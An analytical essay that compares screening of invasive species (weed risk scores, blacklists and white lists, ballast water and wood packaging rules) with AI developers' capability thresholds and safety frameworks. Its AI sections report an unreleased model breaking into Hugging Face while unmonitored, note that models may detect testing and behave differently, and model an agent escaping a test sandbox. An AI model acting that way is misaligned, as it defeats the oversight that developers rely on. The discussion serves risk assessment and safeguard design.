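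They estimated the trade benefit at $281,000 to $410,000 per species and the invasion loss at $6.4 million to $9.3 million. An invasion therefore costs about 23 times as much as the trade is worth, so a plant is worth importing only if its chance of invading is below about 4 percent. By that standard, the 312 species should stay out, though not by a wide margin.

Springborn and colleagues' own statistical model was a fairly weak test, catching 59 percent of weeds and wrongly flagging 23 percent of other plants. They still put the expected gain from using it at $100,000 to $140,000 for each species screened. They acknowledge that the invasion losses are the least certain part of the calculation. If the true losses were half as large as estimated, the cut-off would double.

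The 5.8 percent is also an average over all the rejected species. A plant that scores 18, as the Asian melastome did, is much more likely to be a weed than one just above the cut-off. The best cut-off is the score at which a plant's chance of invading equals the cost ratio, so a test can be worth using to reject high-scoring plants even when it is not worth using to reject borderline ones.

To apply this rule, officials have to turn scores into probabilities. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung (2006), in *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment*, did this for the Australian system. They resampled the trial data many times, replacing its unrealistic share of weeds with a range of plausible base rates, and calculated the probability of weediness at each score. That probability was highly sensitive to the base rate, so uncertainty about the base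 rate makes the estimate for every plant uncertain.

In an earlier run of the method, a plant with a score of 1 had an estimated 2 percent chance of being a weed and one with a score of 5 had a 6.4 percent chance, but the interval around the second figure ran from zero to 26 percent. Both scores fall in the undecided category, so that category includes plants on either side of a 4 percent cut-off. Caley and colleagues conclude that the Australian thresholds make sense if letting in a weed by mistake is very expensive.

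### Does screening pay?

Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff tried to answer this for Australia in a 2007 paper. According to *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), they compared the damage that screening prevents with the value of the harmless plants it keeps out, using a screening accuracy of nearly 90 percent, and found a net gain. The Union of Concerned Scientists said in a statement published by IATP, a US agricultural policy institute, that the gains begin after just over ten years and reach up to $1.8 billion over 50 years.

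The ten-year wait makes sense because sellers lose sales at once, while a weed takes years to spread. Whether screening is worthwhile therefore depends on how far ahead a government looks. Keller and colleagues used low estimates of the damage from invaders and high estimates of the value of ornamental plants, both of which count against screening. But they also assumed, in screening's favour, that it would be as accurate at the border as in trials, which Lonsdale doubts.

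Springborn, Romagosa and Keller (2011), in *The value of nonindigenous species risk assessment in international trade*, extended the approach to animals and corrected for the non-random sample of species in the data. According to UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*, they estimated the net benefit of screening reptiles and amphibians entering the United States at about $54,000 to $141,000 per species. That range assumes that any species that establishes does moderate damage.

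Philip Hulme, an ecologist at Lincoln University in New Zealand, argues in *Weed risk assessment: a way forward or a waste of time?* (2012) that these systems are usually too inaccurate for such rare events, even after allowing for costs and benefits. Assessors lack an objective measure of the harm weeds do, ecosystems respond in ways that are hard to model, and experts have the usual biases of human judgement. Hulme suggests improvements such as realistic base rates and better training, but warns that even an improved system may predict invasions no better than knowing whether a plant has invaded elsewhere and how well the climate suits it.

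The Australian trial gives him some support, since most of the predictive power came from the questions on history and geography. Lonsdale also cites work by Caley and Petra Kuhnert showing that assessors could drop many of the 49 questions with little loss of accuracy. But this is a reason to shorten the questionnaire rather than to stop screening. Screening by climate and history is still trait-based, and if nobody has moved the plant before, assessors have only climate to use.

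Hulme would put more effort into scenario planning, in which managers describe several possible futures and prepare for each, and into finding and managing invaders after they arrive. He thinks this suits weeds because people can survey them quickly and many take a long time to start spreading. It would have suited the brown treesnake much less, because a snake that climbs and is active at night is hard to find.

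The economic studies directly contradict his view of costs and benefits. A later review, *Risk analysis and bioeconomics of invasive species* (Lodge, Simonin and colleagues, 2016), concludes that prevention generally has the greatest long-term net benefit. Much of the disagreement is about the loss ratio. The test in the example yields a net benefit if a typical invader costs 23 times what a harmless plant is worth, but not if it costs only ten times that value.

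Hulme himself does not seem to have given up on assessment. He was one of the 26 people who signed *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management* (Gordon, Flory and colleagues, 2017), a reply to the study that rated ordinary crops as high risk.

### Prohibited lists and permitted lists

A threshold matters only for species that someone assesses. Under a *prohibited list*, or blacklist, officials admit every species not on the list, whereas under a *permitted list*, or white list, they refuse every species until someone has cleared it. The two systems can treat well-known plants identically and still differ on unknown ones.

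The United States has mostly used blacklists of prohibited species. Simberloff (2006), in *Risk Assessments, Blacklists, and White Lists for Introduced Species*, notes that half of the country's invasive species were introduced on purpose, yet most of these were not on a blacklist. He concluded that the system was not working and that the country also needed white lists. The list of injurious animals under the Lacey Act, a federal wildlife law, had only 25 entries in 2011, according to UC Davis.

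Under a prohibited list, the government has to show that a species is dangerous before it can refuse entry. That usually requires evidence that the species has done damage somewhere, so a prohibited list works badly for species with no invasion history. In the example, any of the 20 harmful species would get in unless it was already known to be dangerous.

Australia uses a permitted list at its border. Officials first check whether a plant is on the permitted or prohibited list. If it is on neither and is new to the country, they assess it and add it to one of the lists. Undecided plants may be evaluated further, which can include growing them after entry. Smith describes the system as treating every new plant as a potential weed and requiring the applicant to show how it does not resemble one.

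Inside the border, most Australian states do the opposite and allow the sale and movement of any plant they have not specifically banned, according to *Stopping weed invasions*, a fact sheet from the Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group. Officials may therefore spend weeks assessing a new shrub while garden centres sell known weeds. In 2002, nurseries and seed sellers offered some 8,700 garden species, of which 12 percent, or about a thousand, were weeds somewhere in Australia.

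A permitted list also has drawbacks, because somebody has to pay for each assessment and the process delays the entry of harmless species. It does not require applicants to show that a plant would be useful. Lonsdale once suggested admitting only species that are likely to be useful, on the grounds that usefulness may be easier to predict than weediness. Smith thought the idea was too radical to be accepted.

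The pasture plants make refusing harmless species look more reasonable. Fewer than 1 percent of the 463 species became useful without also becoming weeds, and 96 percent were of no use. Refusing an average harmless species would therefore have lost almost no benefit. But nobody knew beforehand which few would succeed, and one good pasture grass can be worth a great deal.

### When nobody knows the base rate

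An AI developer deciding whether to release an agent has no equivalent of Australia's 29,000 plants from which to estimate a base rate. When a kind of harm has never happened, even the order of magnitude of its base rate is unknown. The developer may still be able to decide by working out what base rate would change the decision.

Economists call this break-even analysis and use it in biosecurity when benefits are hard to forecast. *Predicting the Benefits of Banana Bunchy Top Virus Exclusion from Commercial Plantations* applies it to a virus that Australia tries to keep out of its banana farms. The estimated benefit of exclusion was A$15.9 million to A$27 million a year, and it would fall to zero only if the virus re-established in three years out of four. Officials who think that implausible can go ahead with exclusion without a precise forecast.

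The table below does the same for an AI hazard, assuming that a test catches 90 percent of harmful systems and clears 70 percent of harmless ones, as in the plant example. The loss ratio is the net loss from one harmful system divided by the benefit from one harmless system. If the ratio is low enough, the developer should release everything regardless of the test results, and if it is high enough, the developer should release nothing, even systems that pass.

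| Base rate | Share of flagged systems that are harmful | Refusing flagged systems pays above | Refusing all systems pays above | Best decision if the loss ratio is 100 | Best decision if it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 3,333 to 1 | 69,993 to 1 | Release all | Release all |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 333 to 1 | 6,993 to 1 | Release all | Follow the test |
| 1% | 2.9% | 33 to 1 | 693 to 1 | Follow the test | Refuse all |
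| 2% | 5.8% | 16 to 1 | 343 to 1 | Follow the test | Refuse all |
| 10% | 25% | 3 to 1 | 63 to 1 | Refuse all | Refuse all |

With a loss ratio of 100, the test result affects the decision only if the base rate is between about 0.3 and 6.5 percent. The highest odds in that range are 21 times the lowest, whatever the loss ratio, because this factor depends only on the test. By comparison, the odds at a base rate of 10 percent are more than a thousand times the odds at 0.01 percent. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the base rate, which the test does not measure, and narrowing it down could help more than a moderately better test.

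A much better test, one that correctly classified about 97 percent of harmful systems and 97 percent of harmless ones, would be worth following across the whole range in the table, but only if the loss ratio were near 300. The loss ratio is also hard to estimate, because a useful AI system may be worth far more than an ornamental shrub, and a harmful one may do far more damage than an invasive plant. If someone treats the possible loss as unlimited, the formula implies refusing every system at any base rate above zero, whatever the test result.

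When people cannot agree whether the base rate is above or below 0.3 percent, the decision to release a system depends on where the burden of proof lies, as it does for an unknown plant, and not on any new knowledge of the system. A developer that releases a system unless somebody shows it to be dangerous is in effect using a prohibited list, and will release it. A regulator that requires evidence of safety first will hold it back.

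The 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic for an unlisted route to harm. Testers can measure how often they catch only the dangers they thought to test for. If the test flagged 30 percent of systems with an unforeseen danger, the same share as for harmless systems, its result would provide no evidence about that danger and should not change the decision, whatever the base rate.

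## Controlling arrival pathways instead of judging each species

Officials can score a shrub because somebody has asked to import it, but larvae in a ship's tanks and grubs inside a wooden pallet arrive without a request, and an inspector who finds them often cannot identify the species. *Pathway-based screening* addresses these arrivals by treating or restricting the pathway, whatever species it carries.

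### Six kinds of arrival pathway

Philip Hulme, the critic of weed questionnaires, and colleagues published the standard classification of arrival pathways in 2008. Its six categories fall under three mechanisms, which Essl and colleagues (2015) describe: people import a commodity, a vehicle or vessel arrives, or a species spreads naturally from a region where it is already alien.

| Category | How the species arrives | Example |
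|---|---|---|
| Release | People put it into the wild on purpose | Plants sown to control erosion |
| Escape | It gets out of captivity or cultivation | Carp from US fish farms |
| Contaminant | It travels in or on a traded commodity | Fire ants in soil shipped with farm goods |
| Stowaway | It travels on a vessel or vehicle, unconnected with any commodity | Zebra mussel larvae in ballast water |
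| Corridor | It moves along a route that people built | Aquatic animals that swim through a canal |
| Unaided | It spreads naturally after an earlier introduction | Fire ant colonies that raft on floodwater |

The Convention on Biological Diversity, the UN treaty on conservation, adopted a version of this scheme in 2014. That version has 44 subcategories, according to *Primary and secondary invasion pathways* by Canavan, Avery and colleagues.

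The categories help show who could prevent an arrival. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* (Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl, 2011) mentions a proposal to hold the applicant responsible for a release, the importer for an escape, the exporter for a contaminant and the carrier for a stowaway. When a species spreads unaided, there is no shipment to treat or shipper to regulate.

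Treatment can stop species that nobody has identified because it relies on physical limits that many species share. Most freshwater animals die in seawater, and most insects die in a hot kiln. Assessing every species of wood-boring insect would be impractical because each assessment takes weeks to months. Two beetle families alone have about 51,000 known species, most of them wood borers, according to Haack, Hardin and colleagues (2022), in *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States*.

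Keeping out species at random should also keep out some harmful ones. Ricciardi (2026), in *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?*, presents data from 17 freshwater and marine ecosystems in which every ten additional established species came with about one more that had severely reduced or wiped out a native population. If that ratio holds, a treatment that keeps out ten species that would have established prevents about one such case, even if nobody learns which species it was. The ratio is only an average, though, and the species that survive a treatment may be hardier than the ones it kills.

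Anthony Ricciardi, an ecologist at McGill University, concludes that governments should control the means of transport that bring in the most species rather than focus on particular invaders with known impacts. One reason is that more and more invaders have no earlier history as alien species anywhere.

### Ballast water in the Great Lakes

A ship without a full cargo carries ballast water in its hull for stability and pumps it out when it takes on cargo. In the mid-1980s, a ship from eastern Europe released zebra mussel larvae this way at a port on the Great Lakes, according to Ricciardi's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species* in The Conversation. Between 1959, when the St Lawrence Seaway opened the lakes to larger ocean ships, and 2006, people found a new established invader every six to seven months on average, and nearly two thirds of these invaders had come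 in ballast water.

Canada and the United States issued voluntary guidelines in 1989 and made ballast water exchange compulsory in 1993. Before entering the lakes, a ship had to replace its fresh ballast with water from the open ocean. Pumping removes many of the freshwater organisms, and the salt kills most of those that remain. The ship also picks up marine organisms, but these cannot reproduce in fresh water.

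The treatment itself is highly effective. *Efficacy of open-ocean ballast water exchange* reports a test using pairs of tanks on six ships sailing from the Great Lakes to Europe. Researchers left one tank of each pair full of lake water, exchanged the water in the other in mid-ocean, and compared the contents before the ships discharged them. Exchange produced losses of more than 99 percent.

*Bridging Troubled Waters* (Holeck, Mills and colleagues, 2004) found that the apparent invasion rate had risen since the ballast rules began. The main fault was that the rules covered only ships that declared ballast on board. Most ships entering the Seaway declared none, because their tanks held nothing they could pump out. These "empty" tanks contained on average 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with a variety of live freshwater invertebrates. After unloading cargo at one port,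 these ships took on lake water, which mixed with the residue, and discharged the mixture at the next port.

If a rule covers a share *c* of the organisms on their way in, and the treatment kills a share *e* of those it covers, then

share that gets through = 1 − *c* × *e*

If the rule covers half of the organisms, a treatment that kills 99 percent of them still lets through 50.5 percent of the total, and a perfect treatment would let through 50 percent. Nearly all further improvement would have to come from covering more organisms.

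Canada extended its rules to ships with nearly empty ballast tanks in 2006, and the United States did the same in 2008. These ships must now flush their tanks with seawater until the residue is as salty as the ocean, and inspectors board every ship to check.

In 2022 Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac compared three periods of 13 years. People found 19 new invaders in the lakes from 1981 to 1993, when there was no compulsory control. They found 26 from 1994 to 2006, under the partial rule, and four from 2007 to 2019, under the strict one. That is a fall of 85 percent from the second period and 79 percent from the first. The fall is very unlikely to be luck, because if invaders had continued to turn up independently at the first period's rate, the chance of finding four or fewer would be about 1 in 26,000.

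A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause. Ricciardi and MacIsaac checked water temperature, search effort and shipping volume, and found that none explained any of the fall. Public education and bans on selling certain species may have helped a little.

Species can also live in a lake for years before anyone notices them. Some of the 26 probably arrived before exchange became compulsory, which would make exchange look less effective than it was. Some arrivals from the late 2010s may still be undiscovered, which would make the newer rule look more effective than it is. But if the delay between arrival and discovery is roughly constant, each period's count includes late discoveries from the period before, so the delay alone would not produce such a large drop.

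Other kinds of evidence also make the size of the fall plausible. Bailey and colleagues (2011) examined whether the treatment works in principle and on operating ships, whether most ships comply, and whether the lakes have changed as intended. They concluded that the programme gives "robust, but not complete" protection.

Some of the remaining risk comes from ships that never leave the region. Rolla, Hernandez and colleagues point out that domestic freighters can spread invaders already in the lakes, including upstream, when they move ballast between ports. These freighters can't exchange their ballast for seawater because they never go to sea. Canada will require ships that load or unload in its part of the system to treat their ballast water on board by 2030.

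Onboard treatment also has problems. According to Circle of Blue's *New Ships, New Rules*, some of the chemicals used are toxic and corrosive, and crews cannot simply discharge them into the water. The effect of ultraviolet light depends on the dose, the exposure time and how clear the water is.

A committee of the National Academies concluded that only closing the Seaway to all ships would be certain to stop ships from introducing species. It rejected closure as unrealistic, partly because that would end a trade route. Closure also would not stop live animals and plants from arriving by other means. Grass carp, once raised on fish farms in the southern United States, already breed in tributaries of Lake Erie.

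### Heat and fumigation for wood packaging

Exporters pack heavy goods on pallets and in crates, often made from cheap wood that may contain live insects. In 2002 the member countries of the International Plant Protection Convention adopted a common standard for treating this wood, known as ISPM 15. Haack, Britton and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15*, describe how it works:

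1. A treatment plant heats the wood until its core has been at 56°C for at least 30 minutes, or fumigates it with methyl bromide, a toxic gas. Later versions of the standard also allow microwave-type heating and a second gas.
2. The plant stamps the wood with a mark that identifies the country, the company and the treatment.
3. Customs officers at the destination check for the mark. Since July 2006 the United States has sent back unmarked packaging together with the goods on it.

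Since 2009, the bark must also be removed from the wood, apart from small patches, because insects can infest treated wood that still has bark.

The heat setting's designers targeted the pinewood nematode, a microscopic worm that attacks pines, and chose a temperature and time that also killed a wide range of other pests. They knew that some species could survive it. In later experiments, a few larvae of the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, survived heat treatments that were close but not identical to the standard.

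Insects may also get through because the treatment never reached them. Kilns have cold spots, and a badly fitted temperature probe can measure the surrounding air instead of the core of the wood. In one test on freshly cut pine, lethal concentrations of methyl bromide did not penetrate much beyond 10 centimetres. Some companies stamp untreated wood.

Haack and colleagues estimated the rule's effect in the United States using data from a government programme that inspects imports at random and keeps a record even when it finds nothing. Most port records omit those negative results, so they cannot be used to calculate an infestation rate. Before the rule, inspectors found live wood borers in 0.17 to 0.25 percent of shipments with wood packaging, depending on which countries and dates the researchers included. Afterwards, they found them in 0.11 to 0.12 percent of shipments with properly marked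 wood, a decline of 36 to 52 percent.

The estimate is imprecise because infested shipments are rare. In one of the comparisons, only 36 of 27,185 shipments had borers. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, even at a lenient 10 percent level. The data give stronger evidence that the rule did not cut infestations by 90 percent, because a cut that large would have produced a significant fall in the sample at least 95 percent of the time. The standard originally aimed to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests it targeted, but in 2009 its members changed the aim to reducing the risk significantly.

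The standard may have started to work before the measurements began. New Zealand, Australia and the European Union all enforced it before the United States did, so many exporters were probably already using treated pallets in 2003, when the data start. A survey in New Zealand from 1989 to 1991 found live insects in 4.3 percent of shipments with wood packaging, and a drop from that rate to 0.1 percent would be a reduction of about 97 percent. That comparison is weak because two later surveys found much lower rates before the standard existed, 0.67 percent in New Zealand in 1993 and 0.38 percent in container cargo in Australia in the late 1990s. The surveys used different methods, but their results make it hard to credit the standard with the whole reduction.

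A 2022 study by Haack and colleagues, which extended the data to 2020, is less encouraging. In the baseline years of 2003 and 2004, inspectors found borers in 0.34 percent of shipments. The rate was 61 percent below that baseline in 2005 and 2006, 47 percent below it from 2007 to 2009, and only 36 percent below it from 2010 to 2020. The effect seems to have shrunk even though the rules on bark had become stricter and less of the wood arrived with bark on it. Packaging from Italy and Mexico improved significantly in at least some periods, but packaging from China did not, and neither did packaging in sea containers overall.

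Growth in trade has offset much of the gain. The volume of containers entering the United States rose by 68 percent between 2003 and 2020. If shipments with wood packaging increased at the same rate, there would have been about 8 percent more infested shipments in 2020 than in 2003, even with a 36 percent lower infestation rate. Without the rule there would presumably have been many more. The 2014 study estimated that about 13,000 containers with live wood pests were still entering the country each year.

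The ballast rule has probably worked better than the wood packaging rule, although the results are not directly comparable because one study counted established species and the other counted shipments with live insects. Enforcement is a likely reason for the difference. Every ocean ship bound for the Great Lakes passes through a single seaway, where inspectors can measure the salt in its tanks. Wood packaging comes from treatment plants all over the world, and the random programme inspects only about 6,000 shipments a year. Officers mostly have to rely on the treatment stamp, which does not prove that the wood reached 56°C. By 2009 nearly 98 percent of shipments carried one.

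### Which arrival pathways bring the invaders

How much a government gains from controlling an arrival pathway depends partly on what share of the species arriving that way become invasive. Pyšek and colleagues compared 1,007 alien plants that reached what is now the Czech Republic after 1500. Some plants arrived in more than one way, so they appear in more than one row.

| Arrival pathway | Plants | Established | Invasive |
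|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 93 | 45% | 20.4% |
| Escape | 599 | 26% | 7.7% |
| Contaminant | 443 | 17% | 5.2% |
| Stowaway | 254 | 20% | 5.1% |

Plants that people released on purpose were about four times as likely to become invasive as plants that arrived by accident. Pyšek and colleagues attribute this to people putting the released plants in suitable places, often in large numbers.

However, some of the gap may reflect the plants' traits rather than how they arrived, because people had released about 42 percent of the trees and shrubs but only 4 percent of the other plants. The real gap may also be larger than the table shows, because botanists are unlikely to record a stray seed that never germinated.

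Accidental arrivals are still a large part of the problem, accounting for 36 of the 101 entries for invasive plants in the data. The successful ones had spread across as much of the country as deliberately introduced plants, and invasive contaminants lived in more kinds of semi-natural habitat than other invaders did. Pyšek and colleagues think the abilities that let a weed travel unnoticed in a seed shipment may also help it spread afterwards.

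It makes sense to assess deliberately released plants one at a time because there are few of them, their identities are known, and a fifth became invasive. Accidental arrivals are numerous, mostly unidentified, and individually less likely to invade. Pyšek and colleagues cite a study that found visitors and cargo carrying more than 1,400 seeds of 99 kinds of plant to Antarctica every season. Cleaning boots and crates is easier than assessing 99 plants, some of which nobody expected to find.

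### Comparing the two kinds of screening

| | Trait-based screening | Pathway-based screening |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The species' identity, biology, climate and record | Roughly what the arrival pathway carries, and a treatment that kills most of it |
| Unknown species | Assessors have to leave many answers blank | The treatment affects them like any others, unless they are unusually hardy |
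| Deliberate imports | Officials can admit one species and refuse another | Treatment would often kill the import itself |
| Cost to trade | Importers lose the species that officials refuse, and wait for decisions | Every shipper pays, including those whose goods are clean |
| Evasion | Smuggling and false names | False stamps, poor treatment and exempt ships |
| New arrival pathways | Officials can judge the species only if somebody declares it | Nothing happens until a regulator notices and writes a rule |

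A garden shrub or a pet lizard has to arrive alive, so officials cannot heat-treat it. Banning the whole trade would exclude harmless species along with harmful ones. Officials can assess the species in a deliberate import because they have its name, an importer who can supply information, and time to decide before the shipment leaves.

The live animal trade also tends to favour species that are likely to invade. *Human activities favour prolific life histories in both traded and introduced vertebrates* (Street, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2023) covers 518 mammal, 408 reptile and 132 amphibian species. Those in the US wildlife trade generally bred faster and for more years than the rest. Among the traded species, those that had got into the wild somewhere were even more prolific.

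However, traits only moderately predicted which animals got into the wild. The researchers tested their model on species they had left out when fitting it. In the weakest of the three groups, it ranked an animal that had got into the wild above one that had not about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

For stowaways the advantages are reversed. Nobody wants the larvae in a ballast tank, so killing them all loses nothing, and no particular species can be wrongly flagged. But shippers have to pay for treatment whether or not their cargo carries anything. A low base rate therefore means treating many clean shipments rather than refusing many harmless species. Even before the US rule, at least 99.6 percent of shipments with wood packaging had no detectable borers.

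People evade both species assessments and pathway rules. Someone illegally brought the tench, a European fish, to a fish farm in Québec in the 1980s, and it is now spreading in the St Lawrence River. Neither a questionnaire nor a ballast rule would have stopped this. It can be harder to detect when someone evades a pathway rule, because a load with a false treatment stamp looks the same as a treated one. Pathway rules can also fail when nobody breaks them, as happened with the "empty" ships in the Great Lakes.

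Regulators usually combine the two methods. A foreign plant may have to pass a trait-based assessment as a species, while separate rules deal with the insects and diseases that individual plants carry. In 2012 the members of the plant protection convention adopted a further standard, ISPM 36, for plants imported for growing. Neither check can replace the other, because a species assessment would miss a dangerous beetle on a harmless shrub, and the rules on insects and diseases would admit a weed that carried neither.

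Knowledge of species also helps regulators decide which arrival pathways to treat. The United States does not require treatment for wood packaging from Canada. About 97 percent of the bark and ambrosia beetles native to Canada are also native to the United States, and insects can cross the long forested border on their own. Treating the packaging would be expensive and would keep out very few new species.

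### Arrival pathways that nobody is watching

Pathway-based screening can stop unknown species because it relies on a list of arrival pathways rather than a list of species. Officials have often added to that list only after an invader revealed a gap. The ballast rules followed the arrival of the zebra mussel. The United States began to regulate packaging from China in December 1998, after a rapid rise in the number of pests on it and the discovery of the Asian longhorned beetle in New York in 1996 and Illinois in 1998. The method may therefore miss even a notorious species that arrives by a new pathway.

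That happened with the zebra mussel. In 2021, zebra mussels were found in some of the "moss balls" sold in pet shops across the United States, which are clumps of green algae from Ukraine for aquariums. By then ocean ships had been flushing their ballast tanks for more than a decade. The mussel was already on lists of unwanted species, but that did not keep it out of the shipments, and a trait-based assessment of the algae would not have found it.

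Pathway control works best where there are few entrances and few operators. Ballast water reaches the Great Lakes on a limited number of ships, and most wood packaging passes through large ports. Online trade is harder to control because a private seller can post seeds or a live animal straight to a buyer, and the only carrier is a postal service that handles millions of other parcels. Officials can inspect a sample of the mail, but no single treatment would kill every unwanted organism in it without harming the legal goods.

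Movement inside a country is even harder to control. Canavan and colleagues argue that border rules are fairly well developed, but that most governments have paid little attention to how species travel within the country after arriving, such as on boat trailers, in firewood or in hay. Countries have agreed that by 2030 they will halve the rate at which alien species arrive and establish, and Ricciardi offers the Great Lakes as an encouraging example. Worldwide, the rate at which new alien species establish is still rising despite the growth in border controls.

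## Screening AI systems by capability and by route to harm

Border officials can keep out a shrub or a beetle without knowing how it would do harm, but AI developers mostly start by describing how a model could help cause a catastrophe. They then work out which capabilities the model would need and test whether it has them. A developer sets out this process in a *safety framework*, its published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Most frameworks depend on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

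### From a threat model to a safeguard

In outline, the process has four steps:

1. Staff write a threat model that describes one route to harm. For example, attackers tell an agent to shut down a water company, and the agent finds flaws in the company's software, breaks in and does the damage.
2. They decide which ability would make that route practicable for people who could not manage it before, and set the threshold there.
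3. They test the model for that ability, for instance by letting it attack copies of real software on an isolated network.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, they add safeguards, such as blocking certain requests, restricting who can use the model or protecting it better against theft.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of the framework that covers more kinds of risk, including the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale.

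OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. An unlisted route would fail the first two criteria, because nobody can judge how plausible it is or build a test for it.

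The process worked much as intended for Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's network and tool access, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It also paused internal use of Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

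OpenAI therefore treated an inconclusive result as a reason for caution, much as Australian officials keep out a plant that scores between 1 and 6 until somebody has studied it further. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It judged that Astra could do these things "with the right tools and access", so the rating describes the model together with those tools and that access.

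A test that same summer also exposed a weakness in the process. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. When safeguards depend on measured ability, underestimating a model leaves its safeguards too weak. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists an intention to avoid such underestimates as a common feature of these policies, but developers cannot guarantee that they will avoid them.

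The breach also happened before release, when many people would have expected the model to be harmless. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring during the later stages of training for all models at least as capable as Sol, and began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue later-stage training of their most advanced models. This would move the safety check earlier, but staff would still have to decide which dangers the documents cover.

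### What the thresholds assume

How well a capability threshold tracks danger depends on whether the threat model is right about what stops attackers now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. An AI model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. This assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If the main barrier were equipment or materials, a model could reach the threshold without adding much danger. A weaker model could also be dangerous if attackers found a method that needed less expertise.

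Two of Anthropic's other thresholds depend much less on a particular route. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. Such a system might sabotage its developer's work in many ways, and the policy does not need to list them. As evidence of safety, a developer can show that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, that it has no tendency to deceive, or that monitoring and restricted access would stop it.

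The other threshold is for models that can automate research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic is concerned that faster research could make the other threats it lists, and some it doesn't, develop very quickly. This is close to trait-based screening, because the threshold is a general property of the system and doesn't specify which dangers would follow.

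Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a permitted list puts it on an importer. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would establish that a system is safe.

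The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, combines the two approaches. It names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has a longer list of sources of risk, divided into capabilities (such as long-term planning and self-replication), propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and affordances (such as access to tools). A developer can go through that list and ask what each property might lead to, much as a weed assessor goes through a form. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how it meets the Code and California's AI law, but it still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on its own framework.

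Thresholds are often less closely tied to threat models than the four steps suggest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' published cyber thresholds and found that they typically had little grounding in specific threat models and that many relied on capability tests alone. The thresholds also measure different things. Amazon's depends on whether a model could help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, while Google's depends on whether the model's help would be enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". A model could easily reach the first threshold without reaching the second. Meta's thresholds were based on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, and several companies had no cyber threshold.

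A test result is also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges that this may become more common.

### The arithmetic of one route

Suppose the attack on the water company takes five steps. The agent has to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it, enter the network, reach the control system unnoticed, and do damage that staff cannot quickly undo. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing the route is

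0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent

This is the same multiplication as for the stages of an invasion, and again the steps do not have to be independent.

A single route with a 3 percent chance may seem tolerable. But if there are twenty such routes, and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/32)²⁰ = 0.47

So twenty unlikely routes add up to almost even odds. An assessor who examined each in turn might dismiss all of them.

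Independence here means that the failure of one route doesn't change the probability that another would work. This is a strong assumption, and the result changes a good deal without it. In each row of the table below, every route still has an individual 3 percent chance of working.

| How the twenty routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They all succeed or all fail together | 3% |
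| They share the first four steps | 6% |
| They share the first step | 36% |
| They are independent | 47% |
| No two can ever succeed together | 62.5% |

Many real routes share steps. For example, almost any harm an agent could do over the internet requires a network connection. Shared steps are also good places for safeguards. If all twenty routes begin with escaping from an isolated test environment, cutting the chance of escape from 50 to 5 percent reduces the total chance of harm from 36 to 3.6 percent. It also reduces the risk from any unlisted route that begins with an escape tenfold. Flushing ballast tanks with seawater works for a similar reason.

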